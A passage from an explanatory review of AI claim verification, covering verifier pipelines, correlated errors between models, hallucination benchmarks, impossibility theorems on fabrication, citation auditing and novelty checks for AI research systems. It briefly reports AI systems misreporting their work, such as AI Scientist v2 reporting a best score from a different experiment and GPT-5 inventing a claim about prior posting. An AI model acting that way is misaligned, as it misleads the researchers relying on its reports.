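The pipeline did little to separate true claims from false ones, and how it failed depended on the model it used. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, it answered "uncertain" so often that it failed to accept many true claims. In many of the tests, the false discovery rate was undefined because the pipeline accepted no claims. With GPT-5.4, it labelled nearly all claims as valid, and 75% of those it accepted were false. A verifier that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it is given, so the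 75% probably reflects the mix of claims in the test as much as GPT-5.4's judgment.

Some researchers would not count the "uncertain" verdicts as failures. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue that in science an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. Their system breaks a claim into the smallest conditions it depends on, compares each with the available evidence, and can abstain. Abstaining only delays a true claim if an expert investigates everything marked "uncertain", but the discovery is lost if the system discards those claims. A verifier that marks nearly every claim "uncertain" also leaves the expert with almost as many to check as before.

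### What a second model adds

A second model helps to the extent that it gets different things wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on questions with four options, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

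Some of this overlap comes from the tests, because multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong option and answer keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models were marked wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same option on one of those questions, and 36 did on six others, but flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

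Tan and colleagues' result looks much more encouraging. When Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake on a question every time, the larger Llama3.1-70B also made that mistake every time in only 9.6% of cases. The two findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly.

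A second model's value as a check depends on how many of the first model's errors it repeats. Suppose the second model also fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared failures. A rule that accepts an answer when both models agree would then have a false-positive rate of 30%. If one in a hundred of the first model's answers is correct and the rule accepts 90% of the correct ones, only about 3% of the answers it accepts will be correct.

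Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. Underrating may be the more serious problem for discoveries, since the grader probably could not have produced a new result itself. A grader that reads the argument instead of only comparing final answers could avoid some of these errors.

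In Jain's test, a stronger second model from another company improved the choice among answers by 3.5 percentage points (three of 86 problems), and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points (two problems). Such small differences hardly settle how strong the second model has to be.

Using more models does not necessarily help either. On the Colombian questions, at least one of fifteen models was right 98.4% of the time, but their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). A user without the answer key would not have known which model was best, or been able to tell from the vote which answer to trust.

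### Guessing and declining to guess

These checks matter less if a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health, software and science. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not to half of all questions.

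The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

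A model can know a great deal and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, answers 58% correctly and gets about 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable 5.2's answers are right about 87% of the time and Carbon's about 93%, although Carbon answers far fewer questions. A model doesn't need much knowledge to decline, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%.

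How often models guess can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of correct answers rose by 4 percentage points.

We can learn little from these figures about new claims. Every question in the test has a known answer, and a model that doesn't know it does best to say so. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem, so a model that declined whenever it didn't know the answer would never propose a proof or a conjecture. The test is more relevant to the known material in a new argument. A model that proves a theorem usually relies on published results, and if it can't recall one exactly, it may make up a version that fits. A model with a low rate is more likely to leave a gap there, which a reader can see.

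## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Models guess, and their checks of their own answers miss many errors. Better engineering might fix both problems, or some errors might be unavoidable. Since 2023, theorists have tried to settle the question with proofs, and some have concluded that fabrication is inevitable. The theorems describe idealised models in idealised worlds, so what they imply for a real system depends on how well it meets their assumptions.

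### Detection from true statements alone

In 2025 Amin Karbasi, Omar Montasser, John Sous and Grigoris Velegkas asked whether a program could learn to detect fabrications from examples of true statements. They framed the problem as a game in which the set of all true statements, K, is unknown to the detector. The detector has a numbered list of possible sets, one of which is K, and can look up whether any statement belongs to any set on the list. An opponent chooses K and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, but every member must eventually appear. The detector can also check whether the language model under test would produce a given statement. After each example, it classifies the model as either producing only true statements or fabricating.

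The detector succeeds if all its announcements are correct from some step onward. That step may come after ten examples or after 10¹⁰⁰, and the detector cannot determine when it has reached it. Each announcement is about the model as a whole rather than any single answer.

Often no detector can meet even this lenient standard. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the model would assert them all. In one possible world every statement is true, and in another only number 7 is false. A detector that has seen a million true statements, but not number 7, can't tell the two worlds apart. If these were the only possibilities, it could still succeed eventually by treating number 7 as false until it appears among the true statements.

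That strategy fails if at most one statement is false and it could be any of them. The opponent holds back number 1 and reveals the others in order. If this went on forever, number 1 would be false, so a successful detector must at some point announce that the model fabricates. The opponent then reveals number 1, holds back the lowest number not yet revealed, and continues until the detector makes the same announcement again. By repeating this, the opponent eventually reveals every statement, so all of them are true and the model never fabricates, yet the detector has announced infinitely often that it does. More computing power would not help, because the opponent can do this to any detector that follows a fixed rule.

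Identifying K from true examples is an older problem called *language identification*, which Mark Gold posed in 1967. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when it is solvable. Each set on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that is not wholly contained in any smaller set on the list that lies inside it. In the example, the set of all statements has no tell-tale, because any finite group of statements is also contained in another set on the list that leaves out some other statement.

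Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for exactly the lists on which identification is possible. A program that can identify K can detect fabrications by comparing the model's outputs with its own current guess of K. Conversely, a program with a working detector can identify K by running the detector on each set on the list as if that set were a model's output. The program discards any set that lacks a statement already revealed as true, and the detector eventually rejects any set that contains all of K plus something false. The first set to pass both tests is K. Most lists fail Angluin's condition, so a detector that learns only from true statements usually cannot succeed.

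### What labelled errors add

Detection becomes possible if the opponent goes through every statement, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector can then call the model sound until it meets a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If the model fabricates, the detector will meet such a statement after a finite time. This method works for every numbered list of sets. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback on their errors.

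However, the theorem requires that every statement, including every open problem, eventually receive a correct label, and an expert who can correctly label a claimed discovery has already verified it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can work with wrong labels, such as those that accumulate in a contamination trap.

A model that abstains fits into this game because it just produces fewer statements, and a model that never answers doesn't fabricate anything. But the detector must always give a verdict, so the theorem doesn't cover a detector that may answer "uncertain". It also doesn't cover a detector with access to a laboratory, because a measurement that refutes a statement provides a labelled error.

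### Producing truths without recognising errors

In the same game, producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can learn to produce true statements from true examples alone (recounted in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). For any numbered list of sets, the algorithm reaches a point after which everything it produces is true and new. In the example above, it could always assert a statement with a higher number than any revealed so far. If one statement is false, the algorithm eventually passes that statement's number and never errs again, though an observer who saw only the true examples could not tell when that had happened.

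Panigrahi and colleagues let the algorithm keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection of sets that an algorithm can handle at that error rate but at no lower one. They also constructed a collection on which an opponent can keep any algorithm from ever producing a true statement. Such collections contain too many sets to fit in a numbered list.

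They also point out that a low error rate can hide a large share of false claims, because an algorithm can repeat its correct statements more often than its wrong ones. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 990 repeat one true statement and ten are different false ones. Its error rate is 1%, but someone collecting discoveries cares about its eleven distinct claims, ten of which are false.

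### Facts that appear once

How often a model must fabricate is a separate question from whether anyone can detect the fabrications. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of fabrication for arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The paper assumes a simplified world in which the training documents contain no errors and each states at most one such fact.

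Let n be the number of training documents, and let MF be the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. MF estimates how much the training data is missing. If a fifth of the documents state a fact found nowhere else in the data, then about a fifth of future documents will state a fact that the data lacks. With probability at least 1 − ε,

fabrication rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3q/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

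The fabrication rate is the probability that the model outputs a false statement of this kind, and q is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones. Mis measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If a calibrated model produces each of a group of statements with probability z, their average probability in the source of its training text is also z. Calibration here concerns how often the model produces a statement, not the confidence expressed in its output.

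Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, a fifth of which state a fact that appears only once, and there are a million false statements for every true one. Then, with 99% probability, the model fabricates at least 19% of the time. About a fifth of real text states facts missing from the training data, so a calibrated model must produce unseen statements about as often. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the theorem assumes they are all equally likely to be true, so the model cannot pick out the true ones.

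Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that fabrication is inevitable, since further training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated. They also exclude systematic facts from their bound, such as which of two numbers is larger, and see no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. A mathematical theorem is a systematic fact by that standard because it follows from axioms, so the bound gives no reason to expect false proofs. The bound may apply to details that a model adds from memory, such as the date of an observation, but it doesn't explain invented references, because most published papers appear more than once in the training data.

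A model that abstains where its training text would have stated a fact is less well calibrated, which weakens the bound. The theorem assumes the model knows only what was in its training data, so it doesn't cover tools or experiments. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis justifies letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes.

### Going beyond the training data

Giving up calibration is not enough to escape, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. Let ν be the probability that the model's output is absent from its training data, T the largest possible number of true statements, and u the number of statements absent from the training data. With probability at least 1 − ε,

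fabrication rate ≥ ν · (1 − T / (ε·u))

If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. A model avoids fabrication entirely only if it never goes beyond its training data.

The bound need not rule out the discoveries that AI systems have made, because it again assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that has learned some algebra. The framework also defines truth only by the source of the training data. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, anything that never appears in Wikipedia counts as a fabrication, including a correct new theorem.

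Das and Srivastava tested the link on very simple language models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. These models choose each word based on the few words before it. Models that produced more new text also fabricated more, as judged by a human and four large language models. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether its claims were true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce fabrication without stopping a model from producing new statements. A proof checker can give such feedback if someone has translated the claim faithfully into the checker's language.

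### Generating and classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their main theorem relates such errors to a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half of false ones picked at random from E. The model serves as the classifier, and a statement counts as accepted if the model would produce it with probability above 1/|E|. Then

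generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − gap

The generation error is the probability that the model produces a false statement, and the classification error is the share of test items it gets wrong. The gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. The gap is usually small after the first stage of training, because a large one would mean that a simple adjustment could still improve the model's predictions.

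The proof starts with the false statements that the classifier accepts. If they are a share a of all false statements, the model produces them with a total probability of at least a, because it produces each one with probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training text, the model must produce rejected statements with a total probability of at least b minus the gap. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest is false. The generation error is therefore at least a + b, minus the gap and |V|/|E|. Valid and false statements count equally in the test, so a + b is twice the classification error.

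A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so if the model misclassifies 10% of the test and the gap is 1%, it generates errors at least 18.7% of the time. A model can also be good at classifying statements and still generate many false ones. A low classification error doesn't show that a model would catch its own mistakes, because the false statements in the test are random and may be easier to spot than those mistakes.

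Kalai and colleagues also extend the earlier result on facts that appear once, so that it covers questions and the answer "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, not counting "I don't know", divided by N. With probability at least 99%,

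generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − gap

For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no gap, this guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8% if N is a million, but 19% if N is a billion.

"I don't know" counts as valid here, so a model that always gives that answer makes no errors but has a large gap. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never fabricates, and they conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The inequality relating generation to classification still holds for a system that searches, runs code or does experiments, but the minimum error falls if these help the system tell valid statements from false ones. The bound for facts that appear once assumes that the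 model learns answers only from the training examples, so it doesn't apply to answers that the model looks up or measures.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers this way. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds no reliable answer.

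"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model does better to abstain. An answer that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.5.

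The mathematics shows which behaviour scores best, but it doesn't show that this scoring caused today's models to guess. Developers have some control over guessing, since leading models differ widely in how often they do it. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how hard answers are to check. An attempted proof with a 1% chance of success would score badly under the 90% rule, but it is worth generating if a proof checker can discard failures with little computation.

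### A wrong answer for every model

The broadest claim of inevitability comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They use a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some kind in rows and all possible questions in columns, and fill in the models' answers. Then define the "truth" so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

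| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so more training data doesn't help. When more than two answers are possible, the correct answer to question 2 can differ from the first two models' answers, the correct answer to question 3 from the first three models' answers, and so on, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own fabrications, whether by reasoning step by step or by pooling its answers with those of other models.

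The construction defines the correct answers after the models are given, so that every model fails. It proves that for any list of models there is a possible world in which all of them err, but that world need not be ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real tasks that are too hard for certain models. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ cannot list them all when n is large. But their definition counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, even when the model stops and says the list is too long, which is not fabrication in the ordinary sense.

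Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but object that it doesn't show how often a model errs. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely err, if users seldom ask those questions. For example, if users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth errs less than once in a million questions. They prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question, enough correct training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes.

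Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for any question it has not stored. They use the program only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people see in practice. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. The program would never make a discovery, because it has no answer to any question missing from its training data. The theorem therefore does not establish how often a model must err on new problems.

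Other papers from 2025 still draw the stronger conclusion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because the proof does not establish how often models hallucinate. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that choose their answers partly at random. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, and it counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. For Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a model that never answers does not hallucinate, but one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

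They also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a system with external knowledge or tools, because these supply information about the truth that the training examples lack. This is true of a database of correct answers or a measurement. A calculator or a code interpreter is a weaker exception, because a model combined with one is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument can construct a truth that contradicts it. The result of an experiment depends on the world as well as on the program, so a system that runs experiments is not on the diagonal argument's list of programs.

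## Can searching the literature show that a new claim is true, or that it is new?

The impossibility theorems don't rule out a system that consults something outside its training data, and the easiest outside source to consult is published work. A literature search can look for evidence that a claim is true, or for an earlier version of the claim, which would show that it isn't new. Nobody has written down a real discovery before, so a search tends to find little evidence that it is true and no earlier version of it.

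### Checking a claim against published text

Most programs that check claims against documents work in three steps. The program first splits an answer into separate claims. For example, an answer stating that sotorasib targets the mutation KRAS G12C and shrinks some lung tumours contains two claims. The program then searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble each claim. Finally, a model compares the claim with those passages and assigns a label.

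In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the model receives the claim and the five most relevant sentences, and must answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". Its instructions are to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately", and to use no outside knowledge. Otherwise it could answer from memory, which the search is supposed to replace.

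Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a search finds nothing relevant. *LLMpedia* (2026) never counts silence as refutation, and warns that without this rule a model confuses "the evidence does not mention X" with "the evidence refutes X". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the opposite rule, giving the verdict "refute" when a thorough search finds no support. The day before OpenAI posted its result that the zeta function has no zeros above 7/8, a search would have found many papers about the zeros but none that proved this. The first rule would have given the verdict "insufficient evidence" for this true claim, and the second would have given "refute".

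Each rule suits a different kind of claim. Suppose a search finds apparent support for 90% of true, well-established claims and for 5% of false ones. If a claim is supposedly the consensus, finding no support then divides the odds that it is true by 9.5. A new claim would be missing from the literature whether or not it was true, so finding no support barely changes those odds.

A search can still turn up a counterexample or a measurement that rules out a new claim. Some discoveries correct the literature, though, so a contradiction is a reason to examine both the claim and the published result. A search can also check the known results that a new argument relies on, since a model may have recalled them wrongly.

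A claim may be labeled "supported" even though its source is wrong, like the retracted imaging papers that ChatGPT cited, or doesn't say what the answer attributes to it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that searches for papers and writes answers with citations. At best, the cited papers supported 58% of the claims attached to them, as judged by another model. In that same setting, the answers covered only about 40% of the papers that human authors had cited on the subject. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that larger commercial systems, which should do better, also cited some pages that did not support their claims. These failures were hidden because the links worked and led to relevant pages.

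### Catching invented references

A simpler check, confirming only that the cited work exists, would have caught errors that referees missed. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 accepted papers. Some of the references listed "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors. Others combined details of several real papers, or gave the identifier of an unrelated paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that about 300 papers at computational linguistics conferences contained non-existent references.

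Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a checker that extracts the title, authors, venue and identifier from each reference and looks for a matching record. It searches the references it has already verified, then the web, then scholarly databases. It accepts a reference only if every field matches, though it allows some differences, such as when a preprint was later published in a journal. A real paper listed with a wrong author therefore counts as fake. *HalluCitation Matters* is more lenient and calls a reference fabricated only if no similar paper exists or at least two details are wrong.

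Shi and colleagues tested checkers on 6,086 references, of which they had altered 2,500, and on 3,356 references from actual manuscripts, of which 467 were fake by their definition:

| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real ones rejected | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
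| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

They conclude that the altered references are a good stand-in for natural errors, but their statistical test covered only the share of fakes that GPTZero caught. Results on real references differed widely between the two sets. GPT-5.2 rejected none of them in one set and almost half in the other. They also noticed that the general-purpose models did not reliably search when told to, so some of these scores may reflect guesses from memory.

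Fake references are rare in most papers, so even a 5% rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. If one reference in a thousand is fake, CiteAudit would catch 95 of the 100 fakes among 100,000 references but also flag about 5,150 real ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. An editor could use the warnings as a list of references to check, but not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

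Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, measured the same trade-off in models that judged whether papers in search results were real:

| Model | Fakes rejected | Real papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 5% | 68% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 87% | 18% |
| Sci-PRM | 88% | 54% |

Llama accepted 95% of the fakes and only 68% of the real papers, so a paper it accepted was less likely to be real than one it rejected. GPT-5-Mini rejected nearly everything. If half the papers are real, a paper it accepts has only a 58% chance of being real. That chance rises to 82% with Sci-PRM, which Zhao and colleagues trained to judge the steps of scientific reasoning, but Sci-PRM still rejects almost half of the real papers.

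Many false alarms in citation checking have ordinary causes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools and found that the tools misread references, relied on databases with missing entries and gave inconsistent results. A reference missing from every database may be invented, or it may be to an old conference volume that nobody has indexed.

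### Google's audit of AI-written papers

A system can avoid writing references from memory, rather than look for invented ones afterwards. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that works this way when it carries out computing research and writes papers about it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) announced the same system under that name in July 2026.

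The system collects papers through Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature, and reads up to 100 of them in full. Every reference in its final paper comes from a database record. As the system drafts, it tags each factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log. A verifier then compares numbers with the logs, citations with the abstracts of the cited papers, and descriptions of methods with the record of the experiments. The system rewrites or removes claims that do not match.

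Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from this system and 15 from each of four others, all on the same five problems in computer systems. They looked up every reference, re-ran the submitted code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, and had models judge whether the paper described the algorithm in the code. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on the hardware.

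| System | References that don't exist | Scores reproduced | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

The two systems that invented the most references wrote their references from memory, while the two that invented none took theirs from a database. The audit queries the same kind of database, so systems that use one will almost automatically score zero for invented references. Readers can at least find the sources those systems cite, but a clean bibliography is a poor guide to whether the rest of a paper is accurate. AI Scientist v2 invented no references, yet fewer than half of its scores could be reproduced, often because it had reported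 the best number from a different experiment. DeepScientist invented a fifth of its references but reported nearly all its scores correctly.

People checked every invented reference and unreproduced score that the audit flagged, so those failures are real, but nobody estimated how many the audit missed. Meng and colleagues add that the audit doesn't test whether a paper's scientific claims are correct or new, and that a real reference may not support the sentence citing it.

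Google's announcement contains an example of that last problem. It says that the rival systems described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code was a simple heuristic. The technical paper behind the announcement uses that phrase for the one ScientistOne paper whose description did not match its code. Checking that the source exists and contains the phrase would not reveal that the announcement names the wrong system, so a reader would have to compare the two documents.

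### Ten problems that were already solved

In the Erdős episode of October 2025, a successful literature search led to a false claim of novelty. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes a post by Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, about ten problems "listed as open", and one by Kevin Weil that called the same problems "previously unsolved" and said they had been open for decades. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". Weil's post soon disappeared. Bloom also said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without the exaggeration.

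Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, support his account, though half of them, including Weil, work at OpenAI. At the end of October, 685 of the 1,105 problems in Bloom's database were marked open. The researchers told GPT-5 to search for a solution to each of these. It located published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten others.

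Ordinary searches had missed these papers because keywords are little help in cases like these. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might contain the answer. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes the same weakness in automated novelty checks that search for words taken from the idea.

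Searches like these are useful even if the model is unreliable, because a mathematician can open the paper the model names and check whether it solves the problem. Bubeck and colleagues found the references generally accurate and saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

They also describe a case in which GPT-5 failed to mention a source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, and an invented claim that one of them had already asked the question on a website, it produced an elegant and correct proof of half of the answer. The two specialists checked the proof correctly and worked out the other half, but they mistakenly believed that the result was new. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon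 had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they tried a fresh query, GPT-5 Pro did find Alon's paper.

### Published papers in disguise

Such borrowing may be common. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate novelty. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it. Plagiarism detectors did not catch this.

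Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the automated novelty checks that AI research systems use to discard old ideas. They took 95 machine-learning papers that appeared too late to be in the judging model's training data, and had a model rewrite each as four proposals that looked new. None of the resulting 380 proposals was actually new. The mildest disguise changed "we did" to "we propose". The strongest started from a different theoretical problem, renamed the method and removed exact numbers.

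Each check compared a proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. Liu and colleagues then removed the original and ran the check again. A good check should then let the proposal through, because nothing left in the pool matches it. They also tried the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that apparently had not appeared in earlier papers and that researchers later published at least in part.

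| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
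| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejects too many new ideas, despite its perfect result in the first column. It compares the proposal with up to five papers and rejects it if even one comparison returns "same problem and approach". If each comparison had an independent 10% chance of error, five comparisons would reject 41% of new ideas. AutoResearchClaw has the opposite fault. It compares words, so it caught most of the mildest disguises and none of the others. The results for ScholarEval, ResearchAgent and AI Scientist v2 are weaker evidence about the original systems, because Liu and colleagues had to supply the rule for turning their output into a verdict.

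ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own check. It extracts one to four contributions from a proposal and classes each as a problem, method, resource or result. For each contribution, it finds the most similar ones of the same class in earlier papers, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each of these covers the new one. The program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and computes

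coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

where e₁ is the highest rating. If one of ten earlier contributions covers the new one completely and the other nine are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5, so this number can understate an exact precedent. The verdict therefore comes from a stronger model, which reads the whole list of matches and decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the proposal describes.

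Without the list of matches, when the same model read only the abstracts of similar papers, it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas instead of 1.5%. The final judgement of the whole proposal matters too, because most good research reuses something. A stricter version that rejected a proposal if any central contribution was already known caught all 380 disguises, but it also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. In another test, Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 apparently new proposals. ClaimNov let 91 through, and CoI-Agent let 76 through.

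These results probably overstate how well ClaimNov works. The original paper was always in the small pool, so the test doesn't show whether a check could have found it among millions. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts. The 400 later-published ideas were also less new than they seemed. When annotators read 45 of them beside the most similar earlier papers, they confirmed only 28 as new. ClaimNov had rejected two of those 28 and none of the other 17, so its low rejection rate came partly from accepting ideas that the annotators did not confirm as new. Of nine further AI-generated ideas that annotators judged to be already done, a version of ClaimNov rejected one, while the model that read only abstracts rejected seven. These samples are small, but they suggest that a check can be good at recognising reworded copies and still miss ideas that duplicate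 earlier work without being copied from it.

### Why no search can prove novelty

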